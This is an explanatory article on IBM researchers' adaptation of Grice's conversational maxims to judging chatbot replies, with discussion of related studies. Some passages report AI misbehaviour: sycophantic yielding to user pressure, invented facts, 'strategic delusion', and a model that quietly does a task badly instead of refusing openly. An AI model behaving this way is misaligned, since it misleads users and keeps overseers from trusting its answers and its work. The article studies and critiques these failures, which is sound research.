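# Elizabeth Daly and colleagues on conversational maxims for human-AI interaction

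## Grice's maxims and the 2024 IBM paper

Conversational maxims are general standards for what makes a good contribution to a conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced them in the 1960s to explain how people understand one another. Six researchers at IBM Research adapted them for judging conversations between people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) proposes six maxims. Quantity, quality, relevance and manner come from Grice. The researchers added benevolence, which concerns harm, and transparency, which concerns a speaker's openness about its own limits. Each maxim divides into two or three specific requirements, called submaxims, for a total of 13. The researchers also tested whether three openly available models could apply the submaxims, and found that the models confused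 submaxims with one another. Elizabeth M. Daly, who manages the Interactive AI group at IBM Research, is the paper's fourth author.

### Grice's theory of conversation

Grice presented the theory in lectures at Harvard in 1967. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice 1975) starts from a dispute about logic in which philosophers on both sides agreed that English words such as "and", "or" and "if" differ in meaning from the corresponding symbols of formal logic. Grice thought they were mistaken because they had neglected the general conditions that govern conversation. If someone says that John will invite Mary or Jane to the prom, most hearers conclude that he will not invite both, although the "or" of logic allows it. One explanation is that "or" has its logical meaning here too, and that hearers infer "not both" from the way people normally talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*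 discusses this explanation and the evidence against it.

Grice used the term "implicature" for something that a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the answer is "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." Any competent speaker of English understands that the milk has run out and that more is coming, though the reply mentions neither. According to Davies, Grice wanted to discover the mechanism behind this step from the words to the message.

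The mechanism Grice proposed rests on an assumption that hearers make about speakers. Conversation is usually a joint activity with some purpose, however loose, and each party expects the other to make the contribution that the purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle. Under it he placed more specific maxims in four categories, whose names he borrowed from Kant:

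- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

Grice was unsure about parts of this list. He wondered whether giving too much information breaks the cooperative principle or merely wastes time, and whether the demand for relevance already rules it out. He admitted that "Be relevant" leaves open hard questions about what kinds of relevance there are and how people legitimately change the subject. The maxims also differ in importance, since people criticize a long-winded speaker less harshly than a liar. Grice considered leaving truthfulness off the list because the other maxims may apply only once the hearer takes the speaker to be truthful.

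Grice left politeness out of his maxims. People normally observe social, moral and aesthetic rules when they talk, and those rules can also produce implicatures, but Grice wanted maxims tied to the particular purposes that talk serves. He wrote as if the purpose of talk were the most effective possible exchange of information, but conceded in the same passage that this was too narrow. The maxim of benevolence in the 2024 IBM paper covers some of what he excluded.

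A speaker can fall short of a maxim in several ways. He may break it quietly, which is likely to mislead. He may opt out openly, for example by saying that his lips are sealed. He may face a clash between two maxims, as when someone who does not know a friend's exact address answers "somewhere in the South of France", which is less than the questioner needs but as much as the speaker has evidence for. Or he may flout the maxim by breaking it so openly that the hearer is bound to notice.

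Grice's best-known example of flouting a maxim is a reference letter. A teacher writes in support of a pupil applying for a philosophy job, but says only that Mr X's command of English is excellent and that his attendance at tutorials has been regular. This is far too little information. The teacher must know more, because he has taught Mr X, and he knows that the reader wants more. He is not refusing to cooperate, since he has bothered to write. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to put this on paper. This inference depends on the reader still assuming that the teacher is being cooperative at some level. Adding that a colleague would write separately about Mr X's philosophy would cancel the implicature.

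Later philosophers have found serious faults in this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, implicature can occur without cooperation. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery may answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day. This implies that he was not in the bank, although nobody in the courtroom need suppose that he is trying to help. Grice's reasoning also predicts implicatures that do not occur. "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do, supposedly because a cooperative speaker would have made the stronger statement if it were true. But "several athletes smoke" is also stronger, and hardly anyone who hears "some" concludes that it is false.

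These objections concern the explanation of how hearers work out what a speaker means, so they matter less to someone who wants the maxims only as a checklist for good answers. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge other criticisms that apply more directly to that use. Some linguists consider the maxims too vague to be useful, and others doubt that they suit conversations between unequal parties who want different things.

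### From interpreting speech to judging it

Miehling and colleagues at IBM use maxims as standards for assessing responses, whereas in Grice's theory hearers rely on maxims to work out what a speaker means. They treat a response as defective to the extent that it violates a maxim. They describe their maxims as prescriptive, and for that reason they reworded Grice's short instructions into specific requirements.

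On Grice's account, the reference letter succeeds because its reader notices that it is too short and understands why. An assessor applying the paper's requirement of sufficient information would mark the letter down, because the scheme has no separate category for a flout. For most chatbot answers, this is probably a small loss. The letter's reader can draw the right conclusion because the teacher plainly knows the pupil and what a reference is for, but a chatbot's user can seldom be sure of anything comparable. When a chatbot leaves out half an answer, the omission usually has no implied meaning. The loss is larger with irony and jokes, where an assessor checking for literal accuracy would penalize a remark for the very thing that makes it ironic or funny.

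The two uses have something in common, because Grice wanted to justify the maxims as well as describe them. He wanted to show that following them is reasonable and that people should not abandon the practice. For a time he thought of conversation as a sort of contract, like the understanding between two people mending a car together, but the idea fitted quarrels and letter writing badly. He then suggested that anyone who cares about exchanging information or influencing others has an interest in conversations that broadly follow the maxims, though he was unsure whether this could be proved. A proof would justify the general practice of following the maxims, but would not by itself provide a way to score individual replies.

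Grice's maxims suit two people on a roughly equal footing. Miehling and colleagues accept that a person and a language model are not equals in this sense, though they regard the exchange as cooperative. They still apply the same six maxims to both, arguing that shared standards create common ground and make each side more predictable to the other. A person and a model may comply by different means.

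Other researchers had already applied Grice's maxims to machines. Miehling and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Laura Panfili and colleagues of people's exchanges with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which proposed an extra maxim of "priority" to reflect the difference in power between humans and AI. They also draw on 2023 work by the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who thought Grice's maxims were generally valuable for cooperative talk with machines but stressed that their importance, especially that of quality, varies with the setting. Miehling and colleagues think the way language models work creates a new need for such rules. Designers of older dialogue systems largely controlled the system's output and the course of the exchange. Designers mostly lack that control over language models, so they need a way to tell good responses from bad ones after the model has produced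 them.

### The claim about chatbot faults

Daly and colleagues' central claim is that many faults people observe in chatbots are violations of one or more conversational principles. They trace several of these faults to training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers refine it with examples and judgments from people. In training on human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings, then reward the first for answers that the second scores highly.

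According to Miehling and colleagues, such training encourages models to always answer, even when a clarifying question would serve the user better. They also point to growing evidence that it increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts.

Daly and colleagues match such faults to maxims. A model that answers a question without understanding what the user needs fails on relevance. Padding is a failure of quantity, and invented facts are a failure of quality. The researchers treat sycophancy partly as a failure of "repair", the linguists' term for noticing and correcting a misunderstanding in conversation. If a model agrees with a user's wrong date, later answers may build on the mistake.

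This is mainly a claim about classification. Calling a padded answer a violation of quantity identifies what is wrong with it, but the reason the model pads its answers still lies in its training. A fault can also fit more than one category. Agreeing with a false statement, for example, is both a failure of quality and a missed repair, and the paper's phrase "one or more" allows for such overlap. The authors support the claim with a review of earlier research and a set of sample conversations. They did not take a large collection of chatbot faults and count how many the six maxims cover.

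The maxims can be used in automatic evaluation by an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the responses of language models. Developers increasingly rely on such judges because, as *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) explains, human evaluation is slow and expensive and does not scale. The submaxims are specific enough to serve as a judge's criteria, provided that the judge can tell them apart.

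Miehling and colleagues offer the maxims as dimensions for analysing a conversation, not as explicit design goals. They do not claim that a good conversation must satisfy every maxim, because some matter less in some settings, or not at all. A user who asks for a ghost story, for example, does not need evidence that it is true. The researchers also warn that their idea of good conversation is a Western one.

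Their plans are slightly at odds with the remark about design goals. One future use they list is writing "constitutional directives", meaning principles that developers would use to guide a model's behaviour. A maxim used this way would be very close to a design goal. The two positions are compatible if developers first decide which maxims matter for a given purpose, but Daly and colleagues do not provide a method for deciding.

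### Publication history and Daly's role

The first version of *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), dated 22 March, set out the six maxims and the caution about design goals but contained no experiment. A version dated 22 June added the test of whether models can apply the maxims. The final paper appeared in November in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, a companion volume to the proceedings of a major conference on language processing, held that year in Miami. The header of the published PDF wrongly names EACL, a different conference, and citations may repeat the error.

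Daly works at IBM Research in Dublin and took a doctorate in computer science at Trinity College Dublin in 2007. She appears to have made no public statement about the maxims apart from the joint paper. Some of her other work concerns how people and AI systems come to agree on what the system should do. In the abstract of her 2023 keynote, *Let's Agree to Agree*, she argues that AI systems are good at achieving the objectives they are given, and that the harder problem is making sure the user and the system have the same objective. She concludes that users therefore need to be able to understand and correct an AI system's solutions, and that designers need to track the knock-on effects of those corrections. *Spotlight on Elizabeth Daly* (2026), a profile by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, describes her team's subject, in the network's own words, as systems that influence their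 users while users influence them.

Daly has also spoken about the difficulty of specifying good behaviour. TechRadar's *Defining fairness* reported that she said at an event in Zurich, while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, that clicks are easy to measure but harmful content is not. According to AI Ireland's *Responsible AI in Practice*, a podcast summary from January 2026, she also said that definitions of risk can differ even within one organisation.

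*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this problem that helps people work with LLM judges, including by refining the criteria a judge applies. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), a related paper that Daly also co-authored, reports what AI practitioners found troublesome about evaluating models this way. One of their worries was circularity, where a model helps write the criteria that developers then use to judge it.

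## The four maxims adapted from Grice

Miehling and colleagues divide each of these maxims into two numbered submaxims, so quantity_2 is the second requirement under quantity. They justify each maxim by citing a fault that researchers had observed in language models.

| Maxim | First submaxim | Second submaxim | Motivating fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give enough information | Leave out unnecessary details | Wordy answers |
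| Quality | Be factual, with adequate evidence where possible | Reflect accurately what the speaker knows to be true | Invented facts |
| Relevance | Address the other person's statements directly and helpfully | Stay on the current topic, without unnatural shifts | Answering when a question back would serve better |
| Manner | Be clear, unambiguous and well organized | Use language that suits the recipient's level of understanding | Losing the thread in long or complex conversations |

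### Quantity and manner

Other researchers had found that language models pad their answers, which gives an impression of expertise. Miehling and colleagues trace the padding to the reward model, a second model that developers train to predict human ratings. Its predictions are imperfect. If it scores long answers a little too highly, for instance, a chatbot trained heavily on those scores will give long answers even when readers would prefer short ones.

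The right amount of information depends on what has come up in the conversation so far. In the paper's example, a user asks how much it typically snows in New York City in winter. The assistant says that the amount varies and asks whether the user is planning a visit, and the user says yes, in December. At that point, "You might see some snow" would be too little information, and a long paragraph about the record 36.9 inches of February 2010, the city's snow-removal budget, school closures and climate change would be too much. The researchers approve of a reply that gives the December average of 4 to 6 inches, adds that snowfall varies from year to year and suggests checking the forecast.

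The long paragraph also never gives a figure for December, so it breaks quantity_1 as well as quantity_2. The researchers do not mark this second defect, and an assessor who looked only at length would miss it.

The example for manner is a question about blockchain, the shared record of transactions behind cryptocurrencies. The user has received a technical definition and asks to be told "in simple terms" why blockchain is important. One poor reply rambles and calls the technology "super complex but super cool". Another is full of phrases such as "cryptographic hash functions". The approved reply explains that blockchain makes transactions secure and transparent without a central authority. It still uses the term "data integrity", which some beginners would not understand, so whether it satisfies manner_2 depends on who is asking.

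Quantity concerns whether a response contains the information that the exchange requires, and manner concerns how efficiently the response conveys it. "You might see some snow" passes manner because anyone can understand it, but it fails quantity because it contains almost no information. The technical blockchain reply makes much the same points as the approved reply, so it passes quantity, but it fails manner because the user cannot be expected to follow its wording.

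It is harder to say which maxim a repetitive reply violates. Grice put brevity under manner, but neither of the new manner submaxims mentions length. Quantity_2 rules out unnecessary detail, but it does not clearly cover a reply that makes the same point twice, since repeating a point does not add detail in the ordinary sense. An assessor would probably have to call the reply badly organized.

Miehling and colleagues also motivate the maxim of manner with a different fault from those in the blockchain example. They cite tests from 2023 in which models had trouble retrieving material from the middle of a long text, but the blockchain exchange is only a few lines long, and its bad replies fail in tone and vocabulary.

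### Relevance and the duty to ask

In the relevance example, a user asks how much it costs to own a home, and the assistant answers that this depends on the city, the size of the house and other factors. The user then writes, "Oh sorry, I meant tax". In one candidate reply, the assistant explains down payments and closing costs, which breaks relevance_1 because it does not address the correction. In another, it remarks that economists consider land value tax the most efficient kind. This is still about tax, but it breaks relevance_2 by moving to a subject the user did not raise. In the approved reply, the assistant asks whether the user means the tax on buying a home or property tax.

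Relevance_2 allows a conversation to change topic. Miehling and colleagues define the topic as whatever both parties currently recognize as the focus, so either party can change it if the other goes along.

Neither submaxim mentions asking questions, but the researchers derive a duty to ask from the word "helpful" in relevance_1. A helpful reply meets the needs of the conversation, and those needs depend on what the other person means, so a model that is unsure of the meaning should find out first. The same reasoning requires the model to repair any misunderstanding that has already occurred. The researchers' own commentary shows how easy it is to assume a meaning without checking. They write that the user was asking about property taxes, though nothing in the exchange settles that.

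A model can also respond with too many questions. The paper's appendix reproduces a conversation from a public dataset in which it is clear from the first message that the user wants to know why they talk loudly in their sleep. The assistant responds with questions five times in a row, ending with "What happens next?", and never offers an explanation.

Recent evidence on models' failure to ask clarifying questions is indirect. Daly and colleagues cite a 2022 source for their claim that training encourages answering at all costs. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models rarely recover from a wrong turn early in a conversation. If this holds for ambiguous requests, asking a question early is more useful than correcting the model later. The finding does not show how often current models guess when they should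 ask.

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*, considered what users could do about such problems. They held four workshops with ten participants, who were communication experts, interface designers and regular users of language models. The workshops produced 102 design ideas, from which the researchers derived nine considerations for designers. Several would give the user more control before the model answers. For example, the model could propose a plan for the user to approve, and the user could set the model's role and manage what it remembers. Answers could also open with a summary that expands on request, so the user decides how much detail is enough.

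Another of the nine considerations is that models should guide users to supply missing context. Kim and colleagues put this under manner, because it resolves ambiguity, whereas Miehling and colleagues derive it from relevance. Kim and colleagues had not tested any of their proposals when they published them.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Quality_1 requires truthfulness, meaning that a response agrees with the facts or evidence. Quality_2 requires honesty, meaning that a response agrees with what the speaker takes to be true. Someone who sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but not truthful. This maxim responds to "hallucination", the production of invented facts, which Miehling and colleagues attribute to flaws in both the training data and the training process.

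Whether honesty should apply to machines at all is disputed. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed holding AI systems to truthfulness in the first instance. They define the two properties as rules that cover every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

An outsider can check whether a statement is true by comparing it with the evidence. Checking whether a system believes what it says requires knowing its beliefs, and Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether systems such as GPT-3 had any. Since no system can avoid every error, their practical standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false.

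Miehling and colleagues reply that later research has found a type of belief, or "internal state", in language models. Researchers try to estimate this state from the activity inside the model's network, and a response is honest if it matches that state. Miehling and colleagues add that human standards become more appropriate as models become more sophisticated. The evidence was less settled than their reply suggests, since one of the six works they cite for internal states is titled *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

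Evans and colleagues also had reasons that do not depend on whether machines have beliefs. A developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make its workings hard to interpret. A system with many parts might produce a falsehood even though no part contradicted its own beliefs, just as a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat what colleagues know to be untrue. And if training rewarded both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system could satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion".

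Discovering internal states does not remove these problems, but they matter less for a scheme that also requires truthfulness. A deluded model would pass quality_2 but fail quality_1. Evans and colleagues thought that certifying systems as honest could be part of a wider standard, but objected to relying on honesty alone. The main remaining dispute is whether anyone can reliably check a model's honesty.

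DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, doubts that lying is the right comparison for invented facts. On this view, training on human ratings makes models indifferent to truth. For example, a model with no access to shipping data may tell a user that a package will arrive in three to five days. The model may not believe otherwise, so a check for honesty might find nothing wrong. The answer would still fail quality_1 because the model has no evidence for it.

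### Sycophancy or a change of mind

The paper's example for quality involves both submaxims. An assistant cites a 2013 study and says there is some evidence that green tea extract helps with weight loss. The user has read a blog post that disagrees. In one reply, the assistant insists that the evidence is "clear and undisputed", which violates truthfulness. In another, it gives way and says, "You might be right; perhaps green tea extract doesn't help with weight loss." Miehling and colleagues present this as a violation of honesty and a case of sycophancy. In the reply they approve, the assistant says that supportive evidence exists but not all studies agree.

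The reply that gives way is defensible as a statement of fact, because the approved reply also describes the evidence as mixed. But it is dishonest if the model still rates the extract as probably effective. If the blog post lowered the model's estimate, the reply is an honest report of a change of mind, though perhaps too quick a one. The wording would be the same in either case, so the researchers write only that the reply "possibly" indicates a departure from an internal belief.

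Researchers who measure sycophancy have the same difficulty. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), some earlier work took a model's first answer as its real assessment and counted any later change as sycophantic. By that standard, the green tea reply would fail automatically. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) instead use two rules that an assessor can apply to a transcript. A model should keep a supported position when the user merely insists, and revise it when the user supplies new facts or reasons.

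The blog post falls between them. It is more than insistence, but the user gives none of its reasoning, and an unnamed blog is weak evidence against a published study. Even a clear verdict would establish only whether the change was justified, not whether it was honest, because a model can honestly change its answer for a bad reason.

Sycophancy persists in current models, but its frequency depends heavily on the question. Yang and colleagues tested eight models with extended reasoning switched off. After each model answered, a scripted user pushed a different answer for three turns, sometimes adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal but never real evidence. The models ended up adopting the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting that answer took many clues. When the user pressed them to endorse a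 personal choice, which has no correct answer, they agreed in 77.0% of conversations.

Much of the yielding on hard puzzles happened when models could not solve them. They gave in 35.5% of the time on those puzzles, compared with 3.5% on puzzles they could solve. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason at full length, neither conceded on any of the hard puzzles.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from 13 openly available model versions from different stages of training. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the fully trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model weighing evidence should keep its firmly held answers more often. The two studies used different models and different measures of how well a model knows an answer, so their results may be compatible.

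The same study partly supports Miehling and colleagues' view that training causes this behavior. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, while every model that developers had trained further did drop answers. But even the models that had only learned to predict text deferred to claims placed in the prompt, so later training cannot be the only cause.

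Making models firmer has its own drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in longer conversations with a simulated user. The models tended to yield under sustained pressure, and instructions to prioritize accuracy made them cold and dismissive. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause failure, so ordinary conversations should go better.

### Other cultures and other purposes

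Keenan (1976), in *The universality of conversational postulates*, challenged Grice with evidence from Malagasy speakers in Madagascar, who regularly give less information than their listeners want. When asked where his mother is, a speaker may answer that she is either in the house or at the market. Listeners do not usually conclude that he cannot be more specific. People there prize new information, and those who have it gain prestige by withholding it.

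Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, replied that people can break a maxim constantly and still rely on it. The Malagasy speaker gains prestige only if listeners notice that he is withholding something, which requires some expectation of how much he should say.

Prince's reply defends Grice's theory of how hearers interpret speech, but it does not help Miehling and colleagues, who use the maxims to judge responses. Under quantity_1, the answer about the mother is defective even if every listener understands what the speaker is doing. The problem extends to quality and manner. Senft (2008), in *The case*, reports that speakers of Kilivila, the language of the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea, do not observe these two maxims. The name for their default way of talking can mean joking or lying speech.

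Miehling and colleagues admit that their view of good conversation is Western. This limits their claim but does not show how the maxims should change elsewhere. The limitation may matter little for quantity, because a chatbot has no prestige to gain from withholding a bus time, and a person who asks for one presumably wants it. It matters more for manner, because what counts as clear and appropriate language differs between communities. Krause and Vossen (2024), in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, reviewed 78 papers that apply Grice's maxims to language technology and identified cultural adaptation as a subject for future work.

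Standards also vary with the purpose of a conversation. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that quantity may mean much the same in every setting, but that the meaning of quality varies. Their shorter summary, *In conversation with AI* (2022), gives the example of a scientific assistant, which should state the distance to the star Proxima Centauri only after checking the figure. Even scientists relax this standard when they share hunches. In democratic debate, people also talk about their needs and identities, and sincerity matters alongside accuracy. In storytelling, factual accuracy hardly matters.

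Miehling and colleagues allow that a maxim may count for little in some settings. This works for fiction but less well for debate, where quality still matters and requires something different. An assessor told only to give quality less weight would not know to look for sincerity. Quality_2 does cover sincerity, but an assessor can rarely check it from the text of a response.

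## The two new maxims: benevolence and transparency

A reply can be informative, true, relevant and clear and still do harm. Miehling and colleagues added the maxim of benevolence to deal with such replies. They added transparency because chatbots often fail to reveal what they do not know, cannot do or will not discuss. The two maxims have five submaxims:

- Benevolence_1: do not be insensitive, rude or harmful.
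- Benevolence_2: do not engage with or endorse harmful or unethical requests.
- Transparency_1: make clear any limits to your expertise, evidence, experience or knowledge of the context.
- Transparency_2: make clear which actions you can and cannot perform.
- Transparency_3: be forthright about your willingness to discuss particular subjects or to heed relevant advice.

### Benevolence

In the example for benevolence, a user asks how to make fireworks at home. The assistant warns that this is dangerous and often illegal. The user claims to be curious and asks for just the basic idea, "ignoring the risks". In one candidate reply, the assistant sarcastically asks whether the user also gets tips from doctors on self-surgery, and ends with "stop bothering me". This breaks benevolence_1, though Miehling and colleagues consider it a relatively minor violation. In another, the assistant says "Sure"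 and starts giving instructions, which breaks benevolence_2. In the reply that Miehling and colleagues approve, the assistant apologizes, declines for safety and legal reasons, and suggests going to a public display.

The compliant reply shows why Grice's four maxims are not enough. If its instructions were accurate, complete and easy to follow, an assessor using only those maxims would have to rate it above the polite refusal. The sarcastic reply is also hard to fault under the four maxims because, although it is longer than necessary, it stays on the subject and its warning is sound.

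Violations of benevolence_1 range from an annoyed tone to racism, so the label "violated" alone is little guide to how bad a reply is. For benevolence_2, the researchers do not define "harmful" or "unethical", or say how much counts as engaging with a request. For example, it is unclear whether an assistant breaks benevolence_2 if it explains in general terms why fireworks have different colours but not how to make one.

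### Are these maxims of conversation?

Grice left "Be polite" and other social and moral maxims off his list because he wanted maxims tied to the purposes of talk. He illustrated his maxims with examples of people cooperating on practical tasks. Someone helping to mend a car should hand over four screws when the job needs four, not two or six. Someone helping to bake a cake should not pass the salt when the cook needs sugar.

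These are standards for contributing well to a task that both people have accepted, whereas Benevolence_2 is about whether to accept the task. For example, someone helping to mend a getaway car can meet the standards by handing over exactly the four screws needed, even if they should have refused to help.

Benevolence_1 has a better claim to be a conversational maxim, and linguists have argued about something close to it for decades. According to Kasper, in *Politeness*, Grice's remark prompted Lakoff, Leech and Edmondson to describe politeness in terms of maxims or rules. In *Linguistic politeness*, Kallia proposed adding a maxim of politeness to Grice's four. Speakers could observe or flout it, like the others, and hearers would draw conclusions in either case.

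Dynel (2009), in *Where Cooperation Meets Politeness*, thinks this misreads Grice. In Dynel's view, Grice treated politeness as a background social and moral rule, without giving it the same status as his maxims. Cooperation in Grice's sense means only that speakers are rational, so hearers can look for a sensible interpretation of what they say. An insult can be cooperative in this sense. Dynel also repeats Brown and Levinson's warning that adding a separate politeness principle could lead to an endless series of further principles.

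Miehling and colleagues cite Jonas Pfister's 2010 article, *Is there a need for a maxim of politeness?*, among the works that treat politeness as essential to productive conversation. They also cite evidence that politeness helps establish trust.

The linguists' dispute is mostly about how to explain what speakers mean, so it does not settle what belongs on a checklist. A user can tell that the sarcastic assistant sounds annoyed without any maxim of politeness, but an assessor needs a criterion to mark the reply down for it. The warning about endless principles is harder to dismiss, because almost any desirable quality in a chatbot could become a maxim on the same grounds. Even Grice's original list is disputed. *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* (2025) describes rival systems with one, two or three principles and reports no agreement about which maxims belong together.

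None of this work on politeness supports benevolence_2. Politeness is owed to the person one is talking to, whereas homemade fireworks may injure a neighbour who took no part in the conversation. The case for benevolence_2 rests on ordinary morality and on developers' existing practice of training models to avoid such harm. That is a good reason to include it in an assessment of chatbots, but it means the six maxims are not all of the same kind.

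### What transparency adds to quality

In the transparency example, a user asks for the latest on global climate efforts. The assistant answers in general terms, and the user then asks for a detailed update on the negotiations at the most recent climate summit. Miehling and colleagues assume that the assistant has no access to current news.

In the reply that breaks transparency_1, the assistant announces a "groundbreaking" agreement under which major economies will halve their emissions in five years. In the reply that breaks transparency_2, it claims to be gathering updates directly from the summit and promises to attend the next briefing. In the reply that breaks transparency_3, it says it won't go into the details and suggests changing the subject. In the approved reply, the assistant admits that it lacks this information as of its last update and recommends news sources and the summit's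 website.

The researchers fault the refusal for giving no reason, but this verdict is debatable. Transparency_3 does not mention reasons. It literally requires only that the assistant be open about its unwillingness, and an assistant that says "I'm not going to get into the details" meets that requirement.

Quality already rules out the invented agreement, because Quality_1 calls for evidence where possible and the assistant has none. It also rules out the promise to attend a briefing, which is false. Transparency would be redundant if it only forbade statements like these.

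Transparency_1 adds a duty to disclose one's limits without being asked. The assistant's opening answer in the same example shows how this differs from quality, though the researchers do not comment on it. The assistant says that countries are committing to cut emissions and that the latest developments depend on current events. Nothing in this is false, so the answer passes quality, but on a strict reading it fails transparency_1 because the user asked for the latest and the assistant never says that its information stops at a certain date.

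In ordinary conversation, people can often infer such limits. Someone who hears that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" will conclude that the speaker does not know the address. This inference can fail when the speaker is a machine. Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, describe a woman who asked Alexa three times who had hit the most home runs for the Seattle Mariners. Alexa answered first with the time of the next day's game, then that it was not sure, and finally with the team's recent results. She concluded that the statistic was perhaps "not out there in the universe". This is only one case, but it suggests that "I'm not sure" is too vague, because it did not tell her whether the answer was missing from Alexa's sources or from everyone's.

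Miehling and colleagues attribute chatbots' reluctance to admit ignorance to training. When Google was refining its LaMDA model, human raters often gave negative feedback when the model answered a question about its favourite island with something like "I don't know". Miehling and colleagues think this answer deserved a high rating, because language models do not have preferences, or at least not as people do.

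Daly and colleagues list out-of-date information and ignorance about the user as knowledge limits, along with the fact that models are "not permitted" to give medical, legal or financial advice. This last item seems out of place. A model may know a lot about medicine and still be instructed not to give advice, so the item describes a limit on what the model will discuss and fits transparency_3 better.

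Transparency_3 is the submaxim closest to Grice's own scheme. In effect, it requires a speaker who withholds something to do so openly, which Grice calls opting out, rather than quietly break a maxim.

The same choice can arise when a model is unwilling to help with a user's task. It could refuse and give its reason, or it could accept and quietly do the job badly. Only the refusal would satisfy transparency_3. An assessor reading a single transcript might miss the violation, however, because deliberately poor work can look like ordinary failure.

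### One set of maxims for unequal speakers

Miehling and colleagues apply all six maxims to both users and models, though what transparency requires of a speaker depends on what that speaker knows and can do.

Some of this works better as advice to users than as an obligation. A user who admits to being a beginner follows transparency_1 and helps the model choose suitable language. But someone who asks about a disease may prefer not to tell a chatbot why, and it would be odd to fault them for evasiveness. The limits the researchers list under transparency, such as a training cutoff and the lack of a body, are all limits of machines.

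Panfili and colleagues reached a different view of the inequality by watching people use Alexa. Their study appeared in the Proceedings of the Linguistic Society of America. In 2019 the researchers, who worked at Amazon, invited 23 people who used Alexa at home to a laboratory in Seattle. The participants followed loose prompts, rated each response from 1 to 5, and explained many of their ratings to a researcher in the room. The team recorded 2,279 exchanges and looked for places where Alexa might have violated Grice's maxims.

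| Maxim | Possible violations | Average rating by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 471 | 2.86 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

Relevance failures were the most common and the most annoying. Alexa, for example, gave the languages of a place in Portugal when asked what language people speak in Monte Carlo. Many of these errors came from faults in recognizing or interpreting speech, so their frequency is weak evidence about today's language models.

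The high ratings for violations of quality are more worrying. One participant gave full marks to the claim that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive away. Another asked for the weather in Mordor, not knowing it is fictional, and accepted a report for Vidor, Texas. Seven cases are too few for a reliable average, but they show that satisfied users can be misinformed. Because users may not notice when a system has exceeded its limits, these cases strengthen the argument for making it state them.

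Some complaints did not fit Grice's maxims. Participants freely talked over Alexa, but many disliked it when Alexa interrupted them or made unrequested suggestions. Panfili and colleagues therefore proposed a maxim of priority, under which humans take conversational priority over AI. In their view, the inequality between a person and an AI exists in every setting, unlike that between a judge and a witness, which depends on the setting.

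The evidence for priority is thin, and its proponents present it as a hypothesis for further research. When Alexa cut in to ask "Timer for how long?", the user called this "so annoying" but still rated the response 4. Another user complained about an unsolicited tip but gave a 5, and some users didn't mind the tips.

Even so, the interruption is hard to fault under maxims that apply equally to both sides. Alexa's question was brief, clear and relevant, and it asked for exactly the missing information. Of the six maxims, it might break only benevolence, if interrupting counts as rude. But then the participants were also rude whenever they talked over Alexa, and neither they nor the researchers saw it that way. If only Alexa is forbidden to interrupt, the maxim is no longer the same for both. The unsolicited tips are easier to explain, since relevance_2 already forbids unnatural changes of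 subject.

The study also offers some support for shared standards. Participants blamed themselves for failed exchanges, as when one said of an unclear question, "That's on me." They seem to have felt partly responsible for making the conversation work. Sharing that responsibility does not require both parties to have identical duties.

### Conflicts between maxims

The approved fireworks reply satisfies benevolence by withholding what the user wants. Relevance_1 requires a response to address the other person's statements in a helpful manner, and quantity_1 requires it to give enough information. Suggesting a public display is some help, but not to a person who wants to know how fireworks work, so an assessor could reasonably mark the reply as failing both maxims. Miehling and colleagues do not rank the maxims, but their approval of the refusal implies that benevolence should take priority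 in this case.

Openness and courtesy can also conflict. The sarcastic assistant is fully open about refusing and why, so it passes transparency_3 but fails benevolence_1. Lakoff held that, in such conflicts, avoiding offence generally matters more than being clear. Dynel rejects any such ranking because the right choice depends on context.

Conflicts between maxims matter little when the maxims only describe a response, because a reply can pass on one and fail on another. They become a practical problem when a developer wants a single score or to train a model on the results, because someone then has to decide how much each failure counts.

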